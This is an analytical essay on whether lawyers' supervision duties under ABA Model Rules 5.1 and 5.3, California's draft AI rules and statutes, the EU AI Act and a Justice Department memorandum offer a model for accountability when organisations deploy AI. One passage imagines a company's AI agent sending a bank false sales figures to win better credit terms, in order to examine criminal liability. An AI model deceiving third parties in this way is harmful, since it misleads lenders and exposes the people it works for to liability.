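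Under ABA Model Rule 5.1, a law firm's managers must make reasonable efforts to put measures in place that give reasonable assurance that its lawyers follow the ethics rules. Anyone who directly supervises another lawyer must make similar efforts with that lawyer. Rule 5.3, whose title the ABA changed in 2012 from "Nonlawyer Assistants" to "Nonlawyer Assistance," applies the same duties to help from nonlawyers, including outside companies. Opinion 512, from the ABA's ethics committee, applies both rules to generative AI. It requires managers to set clear policies on permitted uses and supervisors to see that lawyers and staff get training.

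For a firm-wide assistant, someone in management has to ask about ethical walls before the software indexes anything. A partner who doesn't ask could break Rule 5.1 or 5.3 even if no information leaks, because those rules require reasonable efforts. According to Wilson Elser's *California State Bar Issues 2026 Ethics Guidance on AI Use* (2026), firms should also update their policies under California's guidance as systems become more autonomous.

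Under both rules, a lawyer is responsible for another person's misconduct only if she ordered or knowingly approved it, or if she was a manager or direct supervisor, learned of it in time to limit the damage, and did nothing.

Any organization could adopt these duties without a licensing system. The Model Rules apply to individual lawyers and not to firms, a gap that a company shouldn't copy. New York and New Jersey also apply their rules to firms. Elsewhere, if a committee of eight partners and a technology director approved the assistant, the state bar would have to work out which partners had failed.

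**Lawyers owe loyalty to the client and candor to the court.** A lawyer can't use Alder's secrets against Alder, but her duty of candor to the court can override confidentiality. If she learns that evidence she offered was false, she may have to tell the judge. Alder's employees owe Alder loyalty under ordinary law, whether or not they hold a license, but they have no general duty of candor to the valve maker.

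**Several parties can enforce a lawyer's duties.** Judges can sanction lawyers, clients can sue them, insurers can raise their premiums, and the state bar can discipline them. Only the bar's discipline depends on the lawyer's license. The valve maker has less recourse. It can sue Alder if dropping it broke a contract, but it probably has no claim if Alder only declined to place another order.

### What other deployers have to do

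The EU AI Act puts duties directly on organizations that deploy AI, whatever their profession. If a system is high-risk, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority to oversee it. Employers must tell workers before using such a system on them. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but European lawmakers have postponed them until at least December 2027. Some bans already apply to deployers. Since February 2025, for example, the Act has banned employers from using software that infers workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.

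The Act's high-risk list includes hiring, firing and credit decisions, but not the choice of a company's suppliers, so Alder's agent would fall outside it. The lawyers' rules, by contrast, cover all of a lawyer's work for clients. The Act does more than those rules to regulate the provider, which must document a high-risk system's accuracy and limits and pass that information on.

California's No Robo Bosses Act (Senate Bill 947), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 30, has a narrower target. It bars employers from relying only on automated systems to discipline or fire people. An employer that relies primarily on such a system must have a human "corroborate" the result, then notify the worker and, if asked, describe the data it used (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). The state's chamber of commerce complained that vague definitions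 would make compliance difficult, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Of the AI and privacy bills WilmerHale reviewed, only one, about chatbots that harm children, lets injured people sue, so a wrongly fired worker would have to rely on state officials or another law.

California joined Connecticut and Virginia this year in setting up a framework for independent organizations to audit AI systems. According to the National Law Review, another California law, in force since January, bars developers and deployers from using titles or designs that falsely suggest a licensed health professional is providing the service. That law protects the trust patients place in a license, but it doesn't make anyone at the company answer for the advice as a doctor would.

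The Department of Justice guidance of December 3 comes closest to the lawyers' rule against passing responsibility to a tool. "Using SI does not change the elements of an offense," Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote in the memorandum (SI is the federal government's abbreviation for "Super Intelligence"). Robinson reports that giving a task to AI doesn't protect the company or its people from criminal law. Ordinary principles apply if they took part with the required state of mind or, for offenses where this is enough, deliberately avoided learning the facts.

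This protects the public less than it seems to. Blanche also wrote that an AI system's unexpected behavior doesn't by itself create criminal liability. Suppose Alder's agent sends a bank false sales figures to get better credit terms. If an employee had knowingly done this to benefit Alder, prosecutors could charge the company, because federal law generally attributes an employee's crime at work to the employer. The law doesn't recognize intent in software, so prosecutors would need to find a person who knew or deliberately looked away. Delegating the task to AI wouldn't excuse that person, but it may leave no one who meets that standard.

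Under Rule 5.3, careless supervision is itself a violation. Under the memorandum, weak controls don't by themselves prove the state of mind that most crimes require, and they mainly affect how prosecutors judge the company's compliance program. Smalley reports that prosecutors may credit a program that gave AI appropriate attention even if it failed to prevent misconduct, and that technical permissions and instructions to "follow the law" don't by themselves prove that a program works. That last point matters for a law firm if Alder's only protection is a standing instruction telling the model not to reveal other clients' information.

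| Approach | Whom it covers | Who enforces it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Rules 5.1 and 5.3 | Licensed lawyers | State disciplinary authorities | In force in the states' own versions |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Organizations using systems on the Act's list | National authorities, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover | Postponed until at least December 2027 |
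| California SB 947 | Employers | State officials | Signed |
| California SB 574 | Attorneys, arbitrators and others who decide disputes | Probably judges and the State Bar, for attorneys | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Justice Department memorandum | Companies that federal prosecutors are evaluating | Federal prosecutors, under existing law | In use; creates no new duties |

### Turning California's guidance into rules

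Much of what bar associations have written about AI is guidance, and ignoring it is not in itself an offense. California's Supreme Court has tried to go further. On August 22, 2025, it told the State Bar to consider moving the principles of its 2023 AI guidance into the Rules of Professional Conduct, and to consider AI agents too.

The State Bar's ethics committee approved draft amendments in March 2026 and took comments until May 4. It revised them in June and took comments again until August 6, according to the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The amendments are open for comment again until January 12, 2027, according to the State Bar's *Public Comment* page. More than fifteen months after the court's letter, California hasn't adopted any of them.

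The State Bar of California's proposed wording became less strict between drafts. The first draft required a lawyer to "independently review, verify, and exercise professional judgment" regarding any AI output. The June version requires professional judgment about inputs and outputs, but requires verification only for the legal authorities a lawyer cites. This seems like an improvement, because it lets a lawyer check a large set of summaries by sampling. The committee also weakened the comment on telling clients. Under the first draft, if AI presented a significant risk or materially affected the work, a lawyer had to give the client enough information to make an informed decision. The second draft requires her to evaluate whether she needs to tell the client about the AI use.

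The most useful change for retrieval is a proposed comment to Rule 1.6, under which a lawyer "reveals" confidential information if she exposes it to a system that creates a substantial risk of use inconsistent with her duty. The first draft said "material risk," and Bloomberg Law's *California Bar Revises AI Ethics Proposals After Public Feedback* (2026) describes the change as raising the threshold for a violation. But the June version also lists what a lawyer should consider, including whether "unauthorized users or third parties" could get the information. Birch's lawyer, whom an ethical wall bars from the information, is an unauthorized user. Under this comment, a firm couldn't defend an index without access controls by pointing out that the model never trains on it.

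Even if California adopts the drafts, they may not do what the court seems to have wanted. Dent (2026), in *New guidance, proposed rule changes on generative AI in legal practice*, points out that the first proposals changed only the comments, not the rules. In California, comments help interpret the rules but aren't a basis for discipline. A disciplinary judge could use the new comment to decide what "reveal" means, but would still have to find a violation of Rule 1.6. Daily Journal's *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI* adds that the draft never mentioned agents, which the court had specifically asked about. The committee covered them in its updated guidance, which isn't binding.

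The legislature moved faster than the committee. It had passed SB 574 by September 1, when the committee's proposals were still drafts, and the statute will bind lawyers from January. Holland & Hart's *Do Lawyers Need an AI Law?* quotes Wayne Stacy of the Berkeley Center for Law and Technology, who called the bill largely "duplicative" of existing ethics rules. The law firm replies that court rules and ethics opinions vary by place and judge and lack a statute's enforceability. Its point about enforceability is convincing, since the committee's process had not produced any binding rules by September 1.

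A statute written quickly may define its terms too broadly. The July version of SB 574 barred lawyers from entering confidential information into a "public" AI system, which included any system that gives access to anyone other than the attorney who uploaded the data and people she authorized. A law firm's private index could meet that definition if it showed Alder's memo to Birch's lawyer, although most people wouldn't call such a system public. Legislators amended the bill after July, so firms should check the definition in the final text.

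### The case for the model

The main advantage of the lawyers' system is that the injured client knows whom to hold responsible. Bloomberg Government's *ABA Highlights AI’s Challenges for Legal Education and Liability* (2026) reports that an ABA task force asked whether the developer, the data provider or the lawyer is at fault when an AI process causes a mistake, and that it expects courts to settle this gradually. Alder doesn't have to wait for an answer, because its malpractice claim depends on whether its lawyer was careful. Whether the firm can recover anything from its provider is a separate dispute.

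The "reasonable efforts" standard also adapts without new legislation. When the ABA adopted Rule 5.3 in 1983, it had in mind nonlawyers such as secretaries and investigators. The standard now covers cloud storage and AI assistants, and what counts as reasonable can change with the tools. In 2023, lawyers were mostly learning to check whether the cases AI cited existed. A careful firm in 2026 also has to copy its access rights into the retrieval index. European lawmakers wrote more detailed duties and then had to postpone them. The drawback of the flexible standard is that a firm may learn what was reasonable only after something has gone wrong.

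A deployer that pays for its mistakes also has a reason to choose safer systems. Suppose a permission check costs a firm $40,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a leak causing a $2 million claim from 5 percent to 1 percent. The check reduces expected losses by $80,000 a year, so a firm that bears the loss should buy it. If clients bore the loss instead, the firm would save $40,000 a year by skipping the check. Malpractice insurance weakens this incentive unless the insurer asks about permission checks and charges less to firms that have them.

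### Where it falls short

Lawyers are rarely disciplined. According to ABA surveys of state disciplinary agencies, a few thousand of the country's roughly 1.3 million lawyers, well under 1 percent, receive public discipline each year. The agencies depend heavily on complaints, and clients can't complain about a breach they don't know about. If Birch's lawyer sees Alder's settlement ceiling in an answer that doesn't name Alder, the two companies may never find out.

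Judges and clients also enforce lawyers' professional duties, and they act more often than the state bar against false citations, which opponents and judges look for. Disciplinary authorities have started to take false citations seriously too. Law360's *Calif. Judge Doubts AI Citation Case Fits Diversion Program* reports on a case against a lawyer accused of using nonexistent, AI-drafted citations. A State Bar of California judge refused to refer the lawyer to an alternative discipline program and doubted that any grounds for a referral could exist. Enforcement by judges and clients doesn't work for leaks inside a firm, because a client has to know about a leak before it can sue. ABA Formal Opinion 483 already tells lawyers to notify current clients of a data breach that involves their material information. Firms could treat a retrieval across an ethical wall the same way and check their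 logs for such retrievals.

Lawyers can't inspect the model they are supposed to supervise, but the same is true of most help they use. A lawyer who hires a Korean interpreter can't check the translation herself, but she can choose someone qualified, explain the task, and get a second opinion on any sentence that could decide the case. She can test an AI assistant on questions whose answers she knows, limit which documents it can open, and read its sources. Similarly, the comments to Rule 5.3 list what lawyers should consider when using outside help, including the helper's experience and reputation, the kind of service, the terms that protect client information, and the law where the work takes place.

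Supervision can't catch everything, though. When a coding error made Microsoft's Copilot summarize labeled emails, a careful customer might have noticed the result, but only Microsoft could find the cause and fix it. Outside audits like those California now provides for may help with such faults, if the auditors test what deployers can't.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human often absorbs the blame, even if that person had little control over the system. This protects the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where much of the blame fell on the operators. A light in the control room had led them to believe that a valve was closed, but it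 showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it.

Lawyers who get into trouble over AI differ in how much control they had over the error. A lawyer who files a brief citing a case she never opened had full control, since she could have read the case in a few minutes. She had much less if the assistant searched 400,000 emails and missed one because a colleague had indexed the wrong folder. She could have sampled the results and still not found it. The firm chose the system and set up the index, and the provider built the search, but her name is on the brief. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, the judge punished three lawyers and spared their firm. That seems fair for invented citations after repeated warnings, but it would be a bad precedent for cases where a search missed a document.

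Responsibility should match control. The lawyer should be responsible for reading what she cites, the firm for permissions and testing, and the provider for faults that only it can find. Rules 5.1 and 5.3 cover the firm's part, at least through its managers. They don't cover the provider, whose contract usually limits its liability for errors. Holding the provider responsible would require some other law, which European lawmakers have tried to create.

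Laws that require a human in the loop can also leave that human to take the blame for the system's mistakes. Suppose a warehouse company's software recommends disciplining 200 workers a week, and one manager has ten hours to corroborate the recommendations, or three minutes for each. If one is unjust, the company can point to his signature. The EU's requirement that overseers have the competence, training and authority for the job is better than requiring corroboration alone, provided that somebody also checks whether they have enough time.

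Small firms can't buy the safest terms, and Bloomberg Government reports the task force's concern that they and solo lawyers may have to use less reliable consumer products. It adds that strict security standards from state bars could shut some of them out. Leben answers that reasonable care takes cost into account. His reading keeps those lawyers in practice, but it means a tenant facing eviction may get weaker protection than Alder does. Lowering the price would be a better answer. Many state bars already buy a legal research service for all their members, and they could negotiate an AI contract with no training and short retention in the same way. Small companies outside law could do this through trade associations, although nobody disciplines them if they don't.

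The most serious objection for anyone outside the legal profession is that the model mainly protects clients. Alder's lawyer mustn't lie to the supplier that is suing Alder, but she doesn't have to look after it and is supposed to help Alder win. If Alder's purchasing department adopted the lawyers' rules in full, it would have a named manager, a policy, training and strict loyalty to Alder, and the valve maker would be no better off. The same goes for tenants, job applicants and borrowers, who are rarely the customers of the companies that use AI to judge them.

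Professionals can owe duties to people other than their clients. Lawyers owe the court candor even when it harms the client, and the codes of American engineering societies put public safety first. An engineer who signs off on a bridge is responsible for the safety of the people who drive over it, even though they don't pay her. Engineers and lawyers accept these duties as a condition of their license. Purchasing managers have no license, so their duty has to come from a statute, as it now does for workers in California, or from a contract. The valve maker could ask for a clause requiring Alder to give reasons and have a person check the delivery record before ending the relationship, but it may not have the bargaining power to get one if it sells most of its valves to Alder.
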